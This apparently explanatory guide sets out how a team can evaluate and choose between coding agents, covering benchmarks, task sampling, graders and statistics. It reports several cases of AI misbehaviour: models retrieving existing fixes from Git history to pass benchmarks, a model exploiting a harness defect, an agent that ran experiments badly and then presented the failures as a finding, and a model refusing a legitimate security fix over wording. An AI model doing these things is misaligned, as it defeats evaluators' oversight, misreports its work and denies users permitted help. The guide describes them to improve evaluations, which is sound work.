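Cursor renews the tasks every few months. The first tasks in version 3 covered edits, refactoring and bug fixes. Later updates added planning, code review and following instructions, and version 4.0 added longer investigations and managing jobs as they run.

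The company also runs live experiments, because a change that satisfies a grader can still make the product worse to use. In one, it removed the agent's semantic search tool (which finds code by meaning instead of exact words) and found that the tool mattered most for answering questions about large codebases. The billing team has too few requests to run live experiments. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, reports that such experiments take weeks to reach statistical significance.

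### CursorBench 4.1 and its limits

In early December 2026, Cursor listed results on version 4.1 for 53 combinations of 12 models and their effort levels. A selection:

| Model and effort | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon, extra high | 65.4% | $10.67 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 61.3% | $48.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 58.1% | $11.88 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, medium | 57.7% | $3.07 |
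| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 54.5% | $3.87 |
| Grok 4.7, extra high | 48.6% | $10.19 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, max | 48.4% | $1.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 40.9% | $7.60 |

The costs differ far more than the scores. Fable 5.2 at max effort scores 3.6 points higher than Gemini 4 Neon at medium, but costs nearly 16 times as much. Cursor warns that small differences may not be statistically meaningful, but the leaderboard doesn't include the margins of error needed to tell which differences are too small.

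Scores from different versions are not comparable. The table shows four models' scores on Cursor's leaderboard in July and early November, before and after the renewal that produced version 4.0.

| Model and effort | Version 3.2 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, max | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 56.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 56.8% | 29.4% |
| Composer 2.5 | 56.1% | 27.7% |

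Composer is Cursor's own model, so the company has an interest in the results. It also tracked CursorBench scores while training Composer 2, and could have favoured choices that suited these tasks without training on them. A model tuned to the old tasks should lose more points than others on new tasks. Composer 2.5 lost 28.4 points, about the same as the two models that had scored level with it on the old tasks (26.1 and 27.4), so there is little sign of such tuning. Cursor also published a result that put its own model 73rd of 81. But version 4.1 lists no models from the Composer or GPT-6 families, so it can't help anyone considering those models.

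Cursor has a second interest in the results because SpaceX, which sells the Grok models, has bought the company, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. Private code protects against contamination only while it stays out of training data, and in July Cursor disclosed that Grok 4.5's training data had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size.

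Outsiders also can't read the tasks or check the graders, so they can't audit CursorBench as OpenAI audited Verified and Pro. Jain reports that CursorBench's rankings match developers' experience better than public benchmarks do, but the evidence is Cursor's own usage data. The tasks also reflect the work of engineers who build AI tools. The billing team would do better to copy the method than to rely on the ranking.

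### State the decision and sample the work

The billing team writes, "Which agent should we use for the next six months, on requests as we normally write them?" It should also state how large a difference would change its decision. For example, if the first agent costs twice as much, the team might require it to complete at least ten percentage points more of the requests. Setting that threshold early keeps anyone from later calling a three-point lead decisive, and it determines how many tasks the evaluation needs.

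The team then sorts the last six months of finished requests by type and size, and draws 40 in roughly the same proportions:

| Type of request | Under 50 changed lines | 50 to 200 | Over 200 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 10 | 6 | 2 | 18 |
| New features | 3 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Refactoring, upgrades and tests | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 17 | 16 | 7 | 40 |

The choice within each group should be random. People remember the requests that went badly, and a set made from those would understate how often both agents succeed on ordinary requests. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, but that advice is for teams that are developing an agent and want to know whether they have fixed a fault.

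Taking requests from Cursor Blame also skews the tasks towards work that some earlier agent could already do, because it can only find requests that led to committed agent code. If the agent failed and an engineer did the job by hand, the request is missing. The billing team can avoid this by sampling from its ticket system, which records requests no matter how they were finished.

### Restore the code and keep the request

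The simplest way to restore the code is to check out the commit just before the change. At Meta this often fails, because the company's code search indexes only recent code and old compilers expire after 30 to 365 days. Jha and colleagues instead reverse only that change in the current codebase. Some changes can't be reversed because later work conflicts with them. More changes become impossible to reverse over time, so Meta has to keep collecting new tasks.

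An ordinary Git repository like the billing team's doesn't have Meta's problem, but it still needs the right environment. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* describes CropChat, an open benchmark from November 2026 whose tasks come from recorded sessions. In 179 of its 242 tasks, the developer or agent relied on at least one tool that the project's files didn't list, such as a database client. The billing team will also need an old database schema with invented customers and a stand-in for the tax service.

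The request should keep its original wording, typos included. An engineer who rewrites it after seeing the fix will tend to add details the fix revealed, so the evaluation no longer measures how agents handle the team's real requests.

The first message often doesn't contain the whole request, though. In 87.6% of CropChat's tasks, at least one requirement came from a later message. Task descriptions that a model wrote from the first message alone fully covered only 49% of the requirements for work done in one session, and 26% for work spread over several. When the model had the whole conversation, coverage rose to 78% and 75%. It would be unfair to give an agent only the first message and then test it on everything the developer eventually asked for.

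Jha and colleagues avoid this by using only conversations in which the developer sent a single message. That preserves the wording but leaves out any work that needed discussion. CropChat keeps such work and uses a model to combine all the surviving requirements into one description. These descriptions have a median length of about 350 words and no longer resemble what people type. For 40 tasks, the billing team can give the agent the first message unchanged and put later decisions on an answer sheet, which a colleague or a simulated user uses to answer the agent's questions. The graders then check a later decision only if the agent could have found it in the code or learned it by asking.

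### What automatic methods yield

Larger organisations leave most of this work to language models. Few of the recorded sessions become usable tasks.

| Benchmark | Starting material | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest, built with REAP at Meta | Tens of thousands of code changes | 132 |
| CropChat | 5,851 public sessions | 242 |
| CropEnterprise, from the same researchers | 375 sessions on one company's codebase | 56 |
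| EnterpriseClawBench | 5,291 requests | 852 |

*EnterpriseClawBench* (2026) covers office work as well as code, at an AI startup with more than 100 employees. The yields are only a rough guide because the rows count different things. At CropEnterprise's 15% rate, the billing team would need about 270 recorded sessions to get 40 tasks automatically.

Before REAP runs any tests, one model discards requests that tests can't judge, such as questions about code, and another keeps only tests that depend on the changed code. REAP then runs the remaining tests on the old code and keeps those that fail. The order matters because tests at Meta sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the change. Running the tests first and filtering afterwards produced 108 tasks instead of 132.

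Two of the researchers checked the models' judgements by hand. The first model's judgements matched theirs on 87 of 100 requests, and the researchers had agreed with each other on 85 before discussing their differences. The second model's judgements matched theirs on 43 of 50 pairs of tests and changes. These results support the filters, but they don't make Harvest representative of work at Meta. The pipeline drops vague requests, interface changes and anything unmerged, and Jha and colleagues think the remaining tasks are probably cleaner than average.

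The CropChat method also requires writing tests, because 57.9% of the developers' changes touched no test files. On CropEnterprise, four engineers who had written the original code reviewed 28 tasks, with two engineers per task. They accepted the task's boundaries in 94.6% of reviews. In the 52 reviews that reached the task description, they always accepted it and called it an exact match in 84.6%. They did not review the tests this way, although most of the difficulty is in the tests.

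Building a CropChat task took about 106 minutes of computing time and 18 million tokens of model input, counting discarded candidates. By comparison, maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each FrontierCode task. A team that knows its code should need much less than 40 hours, especially for small fixes with existing tests.

### Remove access to the later solution

A task built from past work already has a solution, and agents are good at finding it. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports an audit of Claude Opus 4.8's runs on SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out. The model's score dropped sharply once Cursor sealed the Git history and restricted internet access.

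Leaks can also change which agent looks best. Superconductor, a vendor of coding-agent tools, found that Grok 4.5 in Cursor's harness fell from first place to eighth when it could no longer reach the solutions through Git.

Nobody has published the billing system's fixes on the web, so the team should check whether its own repository and tools reveal them. The agent's copy of the repository must contain no later commits, branches or tags. The ticket may link to the finished change, and a chat thread may discuss it. At Meta, some developers' requests included the ID of the finished change, which an agent could look up in the company's version-control tools, so the pipeline removes those requests. Jha and colleagues also warn about tools that display local changes. After the fix has been reversed, such a tool can show the reversal, from which an agent can work out the fix.

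Cutting off the network entirely would take away documentation and packages that agents normally use. It is better to give agents local copies of both, dated before the change, and to block and log all other connections.

### Choose graders

Anthropic divides graders into code, models and people. Any of them can apply a written rubric (a list of criteria for a good change), but the rubric deserves its own row because a verdict can only be as good as the criteria.

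| Grader | Strength | Weakness | Use in the billing evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Fast, cheap and repeatable | They can reject valid alternatives and miss untested behaviour | Invoice totals, tax, existing features |
| Written rubric | Covers requirements that are hard to test | Vague criteria get different answers from different graders | Changelog entry, reuse of `round_money` |
| Model judge | Can apply a rubric to hundreds of patches | Verdicts vary between runs and need checking against people's | First reading of every patch that passes the tests |
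| Blind human review | Closest to the real decision to merge | Slow, and reviewers differ in strictness | One passing patch per agent on each task |

Anthropic's test for a good task, that two experts should independently reach the same verdict, also works for a rubric. "The change calls `round_money` and adds no second rounding function" would pass this test, but "The code is clean" would not. The team should also mark which criteria would block a merge, as FrontierCode does.

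A team that uses a model to judge patches should check its verdicts against those of human reviewers, calculating agreement separately for the patches the reviewers accepted and those they rejected. Suppose reviewers accept 24 of 30 patches and the model accepts all 30. Overall agreement is 80%, even though the model accepted all six patches the reviewers rejected.

In CropChat, a model judge scores each patch three times for clarity, design and fit with the repository. Among patches that passed the tests, the judge rejected 2.1% on public projects and 12.6% on the company codebase. The 12.6% figure is rough because it comes from one model in three harnesses on 56 tasks. Still, it suggests that a team with an old, private codebase has more reason than most to check the quality of patches that pass the tests.

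For the human review, the team can use its existing sheet for judging whether a passing change fits the project. To keep the review blind, someone must first remove model names and any commit messages whose style could identify the model.

### Check each grader with known patches

Before any agent runs, the team can give the grader four patches whose correct verdict it already knows, much as the authors of ExpertCrowd-SWE did. For the request about credit notes that are a cent off:

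| Patch | Correct verdict | What a wrong verdict suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Good patch: the change the team merged | Pass, on three runs in a row | A broken environment, or tests that vary by chance |
| Untouched repository | Fail | The tests don't check the requested change |
| Valid alternative: calls `round_money` in a different but suitable place | Pass | The tests depend on how the original fix was organised |
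| Lazy patch: corrects only the invoice named in the request | Fail | The tests try too few inputs |

The first two take minutes. The valid alternative takes longest because someone has to solve the task again without looking at the merged change, though an agent can write a first version.

These checks caught gaps in CropChat's tests during its construction. The researchers had a model make broken copies of each good patch, with each copy violating one requirement. The first versions of the tests missed 271 of the 1,307 copies (20.7%). The researchers then had an agent solve each task without seeing the answer, and a model reviewed the agent's patch. If the review and the tests disagreed, the model that had written the tests revised them.

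On 30 tasks whose tests they had revised, the researchers compared the original and revised tests' verdicts on patches by GPT-5.6 Terra. The revised tests rejected 34% of correct patches, down from 68%, but accepted 24.3% of wrong ones, up from 8.1%. These figures are uncertain because another model, GPT-6 Astra, decided which patches were correct, but the trade-off is a familiar one. Whenever the team loosens a test to let a valid alternative through, it should run the lazy patch again.

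### Run the 40 tasks

The team runs both agents three times on each task, which makes 240 runs. Three runs are worthwhile because results vary a lot between attempts. In CropChat, 22.8% of task-agent combinations passed on some attempts and failed on others. At CursorBench's prices, one agent's 120 runs would cost about $460 with Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort and about $5,800 with Fable 5.2 at max effort.

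Suppose the team counts a task as solved if at least two of the three runs pass. The first agent solves 28 of the 40 tasks (70%) and the second solves 24 (60%). Both agents solve 22 of the tasks and both fail ten. Of the other eight, the first agent solves six and the second solves two.

The standard-error formula gives the first agent's 70% a margin of about ±14 points. Comparing the agents task by task gives a lead of 10 points, with a margin of about ±13.5. If the two agents were equally good, a split at least as uneven as six to two would still occur 29% of the time. The team had said a ten-point lead would change its mind, but it can't tell from these results whether the lead is real.

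How many tasks would it have needed? For shared tasks, the answer depends on the gap and on how often the agents disagree, both written as fractions:

`tasks = (1.96 × √disagreement + 0.84 × √(disagreement − gap²))² / gap²`

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 gives 80% power, so the evaluation would detect a real gap of this size four times out of five. With a gap of 0.1 and disagreement on 20% of the tasks, the formula gives about 154 tasks. If the agents disagreed on 30% of the tasks, it would give about 233.

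Giving each agent its own sample of tasks would be much less efficient. To distinguish 70% from 60%:

`tasks per agent = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 353`

That is 706 tasks in all. A team uses this weaker design when it assigns half its incoming requests to each agent and compares success rates.

Meta's 132 tasks are also fewer than 154. Five models scored between 42.9% and 58.2% on Harvest, and the top three were within about one point of each other. Jha and colleagues recommend using the gaps between groups of models and ignoring the order within the top group.

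### What 40 tasks can still reveal

About 35 tasks would be enough to detect a large difference, such as one agent being 25 points better when the two disagree on 30% of the tasks. When agents disagree on only eight tasks, as here, the first agent would have to win all eight for the difference to be significant, since even a split of seven to one falls just short (p = 0.07).

A small set of tasks is better for finding kinds of failure than for measuring small differences in scores. A fault that affects one task in ten has a 98.5% chance of appearing at least once in 40 tasks (1 − 0.9⁴⁰). METR (2025) found from only 18 tasks in two open-source projects that agents of the time often wrote working code that nobody could merge as it stood, because of missing tests or problems with formatting or general quality. The maintainers of the web framework Ruby on Rails score models on just 63 runs. Ruby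 on Rails (2026) reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash refused to fix a security flaw because of the wording of the bug report. That failure would matter to a team that files many security reports, whatever the model's average score.

Not finding a fault is weaker evidence than finding one. If neither agent changes an old invoice in 40 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as 7%, which is far too high for a billing system. So the team needs a safeguard, such as a check that blocks changes to issued invoices.

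Review time can also separate the agents sooner than success rates do. If reviewers spend 12 minutes on a typical patch from one agent and 25 minutes on a typical patch from the other, and the pattern holds across most of the tasks, the team may be able to choose an agent even though the solve rates are tied. Reviewing one passing patch per agent for each solved task means reviewing 52 patches here, which takes about 13 hours at 15 minutes each.

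### Read the failures, and some of the passes

The team should start with the ten tasks that both agents failed. According to Anthropic, when a leading model never passes a task in many attempts, the task is usually broken. In the billing system, the cause might be a missing tax table or a test that expects a particular file name. Whoever decides whether a task is broken should not know which agent would benefit. The team must then rerun both agents on the repaired version.

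Passes can also mislead. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes an Anthropic engineer, Buleandra, who was about to report a large gain by a newer model. The logs showed that the model often limited the number of rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Much of the gain disappeared when Buleandra fixed the defect. Cursor's staff also checked the logs for misleading passes when Claude Fable 5 set a record on CursorBench. They concluded that its successes were genuine, though that account comes from Anthropic, which sells the model.

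Four faults are common enough to look for every time:

| What went wrong | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks are too easy | Both agents solve nearly all of them and rarely disagree | Check whether the sampling favoured small fixes, and add larger requests |
| The fix leaked | A score jumps here but not on other tests, or the log shows a search of later commits | Close the leak and rerun every agent |
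| Someone polished the requests afterwards | They name files or functions that only the fix revealed, and are longer than recent tickets | Restore the text from the ticket's history |
| The team tuned the agent to the set | Scores rise on these tasks but not on new ones | Test on requests that nobody used for tuning |

Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how the jump in the second row revealed a leak in the company's own training. Removing the Git history fixed only the most obvious problem, and staff found more tricks by reading samples of the runs.

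The team can tune its instructions to the tasks without intending to cheat. Each time it reads a failure and adds a line to `AGENTS.md`, the instructions fit these 40 tasks a little better. Setting ten tasks aside gives only a rough check, because a 70% score on ten tasks has a margin of about ±28 points. Regularly replacing some of the tasks is a better defence. The team could replace half of them every six months and run its current agent on both the old and the new ones. The 20 tasks that stay provide a comparison with the previous round, and the 20 new ones show whether the improvements carry over.

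## Combining public scores with your own results

The first agent scored ten points higher on the billing team's 40 tasks, but the margin of error is about ±13.5 points. Public benchmarks have many more tasks, though none from the billing system. The team can still use public scores to decide which agents to test, check its own setup, and form an initial expectation, which it can then revise using its local results.

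### Shortlisting candidates

Testing an agent locally takes hours of reviewers' time, so a team with a long list of candidates has to drop most of them beforehand. How far behind an agent must be depends on how well public leads carry over to the team's own work. Suppose the true lead on the team's work differs from the public lead with a standard deviation of 8 points. (The 8 is an illustrative figure.) An agent that trails in public could still be the better one locally:

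| Points behind on public benchmarks | Chance of being better on the team's work |
|---|---|
| 3 | 35% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 20 | Under 1% |

Based on these numbers, the team should keep an agent that trails by three points and can drop one that trails by 20. The scores should come from tasks like the team's own, because rankings can change with the type of task. For example, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's general index but trails it on Epoch's software index.

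Small leads in public scores are uncertain. In 2025, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's o3 a score of 147.1 on its index (90% interval 145.3 to 148.5) and Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3). The intervals overlap, so o3's lead was no reason to leave Gemini out of a trial.

Cost and speed can also rule out a candidate. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task in Artificial Analysis's tests. Three runs of 40 tasks at that price would cost about $3,200. The billing team's requests may cost less, but an engineer who wants an answer within a few minutes probably needs a faster model.

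### Reproducing a published result on a subset

Before blaming an agent for poor local results, the team should find out whether its own setup works. It can do this with a small part of a public benchmark:

1. Choose a published run that lists its result on every task, along with the model, harness and settings.
2. Draw 60 of the tasks at random.
3. Run the same model on them with the same harness and settings, on the team's own machines.
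4. Compare the two runs task by task.

Suppose the published score is 80%. If the team knew only that total, a score of 70% on 60 tasks would prove little, because the choice of tasks alone could shift the result by about ten points.

The task-by-task results are more informative. If the published run solved 48 of these 60 tasks, and the team's run solved 42 of the same 48 and no others, the team has six losses and no gains. Chance variation between runs should produce some of each. If the setups were equivalent, all six differences would go the same way only about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). The team then reads the logs for those six tasks and might find that its proxy server blocked the same package in all of them.

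A cheap model is good enough for this because the aim is to test the setup. But some faults affect only one model, as when OpenCode cut off Qwen's long responses, so the team should also run about ten of the tasks with each candidate that has a comparable published result. A result well above the published one is also suspicious, because the agent may have found the original fixes on the web.

Reproducing a public score checks the container, the network and the limits. The graders for the billing tasks need a separate check, using patches already known to be correct or incorrect.

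### Revising the expectation with local results

The team can now combine the two kinds of evidence, giving more weight to the more precise one. All the numbers here are illustrative, although the local ones match the 40-task example:

| | Lead of the first agent | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from public scores | 3 points | 8 points, for how well such leads have carried over before |
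| Measured on the team's tasks | 10 points | 7 points, the standard error of the local test |

The weight of each is one divided by its squared standard deviation:

`combined lead = (public weight × public lead + local weight × local lead) / (public weight + local weight)`

`combined standard deviation = 1 / √(public weight + local weight)`

1. The public weight is 1/8² = 0.0156.
2. The local weight is 1/7² = 0.0204.
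3. The combined lead is (0.0156 × 3 + 0.0204 × 10) / 0.0360, or about 7.0 points.
4. Its standard deviation is 1/√0.0360, or about 5.3 points.

The estimate is therefore 7 points, give or take 5.3. If both uncertainties follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, there is about a 91% chance that the first agent is better on this kind of work. That figure is only approximate because the agents disagreed on just eight tasks.

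This doesn't contradict the local test's p-value of 29%, which is calculated on the assumption that the agents are equally good.

The team had decided that the first agent, which costs twice as much, would be worth choosing only if it completed at least ten percentage points more of the requests. The combined estimate gives only a 28% chance of a lead that large. Most teams in this position should choose the cheaper agent, or test further if a wrong choice would be expensive.

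The 8 is the hardest number to justify, so the team should try others:

| Starting expectation | Combined lead | Chance the first agent is better | Chance its lead is at least ten points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ± 4 (public leads carry over well) | 4.7 ± 3.5 | 91% | 6% |
| 3 ± 8 | 7.0 ± 5.3 | 91% | 28% |
| 3 ± 16 (they carry over poorly) | 8.9 ± 6.4 | 92% | 43% |
| None (local test only) | 10.0 ± 7.0 | 92% | 50% |
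| −3 ± 8 (public scores favour the other agent) | 4.4 ± 5.3 | 80% | 14% |

If public leads carry over poorly, the combined estimate moves towards the local result. The chance that the first agent is better hardly changes, because it leads in both sets of results, but the likely size of its lead changes, and so does the decision about price. The estimate also depends on which public lead the team starts from. If it uses the 0.4-point lead that remained after its matched reruns, the combined lead is 5.8 points and the chance that the first agent is better is 87%.

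A team that has run several local tests can estimate the 8 from its own records. For each pair of agents, it subtracts the public lead from the local one, then calculates the standard deviation of these differences. Part of that spread is noise in the local tests, which the team has to remove. If the differences have a standard deviation of 10.6 and each local test has a standard error of 7, the remainder is √(10.6² − 7²), or about 8. A team without such records can only try a range of values.

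### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI has compared its index with results on work its staff do regularly. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about the same context a new hire would get. Each model had one attempt per task and no human help.

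The score is the share of rubric items that the work met, judged by the standards Epoch applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, although Astra was three points ahead on the index at the time. In November, Hong tested six models, including the two then at the top of the index, and again none met Epoch's standard.

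Astra's lead on the index therefore didn't show up in the October averages. But index points aren't percentage points, and 11 tasks are too few to show how well such leads usually carry over. If one model scores 90% on a task and its rival scores zero, that task alone shifts the gap between their averages by about eight percentage points.

Much of this work also isn't coding. Models did better on clearly defined tasks, including coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models. The billing team therefore can't use these tests to estimate how well public coding scores predict results on its own requests.

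Larger differences seem to carry over better. The open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) in the October test struggled even with well-defined tasks, and the best of them also trail on Epoch's cybersecurity index.

Hong and colleagues stress that a score of 65% still means the agent failed the task, since Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it. They also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Removing such tasks keeps the test hard, but a team that wants to know what share of its work an agent can do should keep the tasks the agent has mastered in its own test.

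### METR's studies of developer productivity

A team may care more about how much time an agent saves than how many tasks it completes. METR has measured this in randomised experiments. In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, as described by the blogger Simon Willison. They listed tasks, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI tools on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI tools were allowed, with an interval from 2% to 39%.

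That result is now history, because the tools have changed so much. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report the results:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|
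| Ten from the original study | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new ones | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both intervals include zero change, and Becker and colleagues consider the estimates unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

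Suppose a developer has 30 equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for ten of them but doesn't affect the rest. The true saving is 17%. If the developer leaves five of those ten tasks out of the experiment, the measured saving is only 10%.

Some evidence suggests that the real tasks followed this pattern. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a 6% speed-up overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The first study had some of the same problem. One of its developers writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he avoided submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI.

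Becker and colleagues think the true speed-up was probably larger than they measured. They also list problems that would affect a trial in the billing team. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others did unrelated work while an agent ran, so they couldn't tell how much time a task had taken. The quality of some developers' code also depended on whether they could use AI.

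METR's newest pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the selection of tasks by giving everyone the same one. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, and the pilot compares two models, as the billing team needs to do. But it covers a single optimisation task, so the speed-up could be very different for other work.

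### When a public average is the better guide

One can object that local tests are a poor reason to overrule public scores. They are small, they take time from people with other work, and the people who run them often already prefer one agent. An average over several benchmarks may predict an agent's performance better than a handful of local tasks.

This is often right, and you can tell when from the weights. The table gives the local test's share of the total weight if the two agents disagree on 20% of the tasks and one leads by ten points.

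| Local tasks | Public leads carry over well (± 4) | Moderately (± 8) | Poorly (± 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 25% | 57% |
| 40 | 25% | 57% | 84% |
| 160 | 57% | 84% | 96% |

With only ten of a team's own tasks, a ten-point lead is a difference of one task, so the team should rely mainly on the public average unless public leads carry over poorly to its work. If public leads carry over moderately well, results from forty tasks deserve slightly more weight than the public scores. Public leads probably carry over well if the team mostly fixes clearly described bugs in common languages and several benchmarks with matched settings agree. In that case, the team might need more than 100 tasks of its own to learn much more.

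The table accounts for chance but not bias. If reviewers know which agent wrote a patch and favour one by five points, testing 160 tasks won't remove that bias. Unwelcome results are also easy to explain away. Ruby on Rails (2026), whose maintainers run each task in their benchmark three times, reports that Fable 5.1 completed around 95% of tasks in preliminary runs but "got unlucky in the official run". That may be true, but a team should decide beforehand which runs count.

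Public scores have biases, such as those from memorised fixes and tuning by developers, and averaging more benchmarks won't remove a bias they share. The case for local tests is strongest when the work differs most from the benchmarks, as in an old private codebase with brief requests and unwritten rules. Jain found that Cursor's internal tasks track live use better than public benchmarks do, which supports testing locally, although Cursor has far more sessions to draw on than the billing team. Maintainers in METR's merge study would have rejected about half of the patches that passed, which is another reason to test locally.

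### When public and local results disagree

In the example, the public lead is 3 points and the local lead is 10. The two results are consistent, because the 7-point difference between them is within the expected spread of √(8² + 7²), or 10.6 points. If the difference were more than about 21 points, twice that spread, the team should look for a fault.

Suppose in a later round the public scores put the first agent three points ahead, but the local test puts the second agent 20 points ahead. With the same uncertainties, the formula would give the second agent a combined lead of ten points. If one of the results is wrong, that average is wrong too, so the team should investigate the disagreement before combining them.

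The team checks the harness first because a fault in the setup can spoil many results. It repeats the subset check for both agents, then compares their effort settings and limits. It should also confirm that the intended model did the work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests in which Claude Opus 4.8 answered some prompts that Claude Fable 5 had refused. Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when evaluators counted those answers, but much lower when they counted refusals as failures.

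**Grader.** Next, the team reads the tasks that only one agent solved and reruns the known patches. It also checks how the grader treats refusals and partial successes. In their benchmark of professional work, Kan and colleagues publish a second leaderboard that leaves out three fields where safety filters sometimes block an answer, and that gives partial credit in law and finance. They think either version is defensible. For the billing team, a refusal to fix a security fault is a failure regardless of the model's ability.

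**Task mix.** Once the first two checks are done, the team can compare the agents on each type of request:

`overall lead = sum of (share of each type × lead on that type)`

Here is how the 20-point lead, eight tasks out of 40, might shrink:

| Check | What the team finds | Second agent's remaining lead |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | A length limit cut off three of the first agent's attempts, which succeed when rerun | Five tasks (12.5 points) |
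| Grader | Tests rejected two of the first agent's valid solutions because of a function name | Three tasks (7.5 points) |
| Task mix | The rest of the lead comes from the 12 feature requests | Three tasks, a 25-point lead on features |

The remaining gap between the public and local leads is 10.5 points. It could easily be chance, but it could also be a real difference that matters to the team. If feature requests rise from 30% to 60% of the team's requests, the same results would give the second agent a 15-point lead. Twelve requests are too few to rely on that figure, but the team can use it to decide what to test next.

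The team has to check the second agent's failures for the same faults. Otherwise the team will tend to keep correcting the local result until it matches the public one.

### Running a limited trial

If the checks don't settle which agent to use, the team can try both on live work for a month. The team records each incoming request before randomly assigning it to an agent, so engineers can't save the awkward jobs for the agent they trust. Abandoned requests stay in the results, and the safeguard against changing issued invoices stays on throughout.

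The trial should measure the time people spend on each change until it is merged. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 companies and found that coding agents raised coding productivity, but the gains didn't fully carry over to the companies' output. Reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, which a team would miss if it timed only the coding.

Your own results should also show whether the finished work was worth doing. In its May survey of AI use, METR (2026) separates speed (how long a task takes) from value (what a person's team or leadership would find valuable). An agent that quickly finishes clean-up jobs nobody needed improves speed but adds little value.

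A team can't detect a small difference in success rates from a month of requests, but it may detect a difference in review time. Suppose each agent produces 30 changes, and review times have a standard deviation of 15 minutes. The 95% margin of error on the difference in average review time is about ±7.6 minutes, small enough to distinguish an agent whose changes take an average of 12 minutes to review from one whose changes take 25. The team should set an end date and agree to choose the cheaper agent if the two are still tied by then.

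### What should prompt a new test

Results can go out of date within weeks. Claude Fable 5 failed all three attempts at a Rails task worded like a security report, while Fable 5.1 fixed every fault in the same report. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in the November 11 issue of *The Epoch Brief* that the next version, Fable 5.2, scored 174 on Epoch's index. That is eight points more than Fable 5.1 had in October, or about seven months of progress at the index's average pace. Epoch AI recommends regularly rechecking AI on a set of tasks that people do at work.

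Not every change calls for a full evaluation:

| What changed | What the billing team should do |
|---|---|
| A new version of the model or harness | Run the tasks the old version failed and a random ten that it passed, then all 40 if the results differ noticeably |
| A new candidate with a large public lead | Check its setup on the public subset, then run all 40 tasks |
| The price | Recalculate the cost per solved task from the existing runs |
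| The team's work, such as a move from bug fixes to new features | Draw new tasks from recent requests |
| The public benchmark, through repairs or a new version | Recalculate the starting expectation and keep the local results |
| Review times or rejections rise well above what the test suggested | Read the recent failures, then test again on requests like them |
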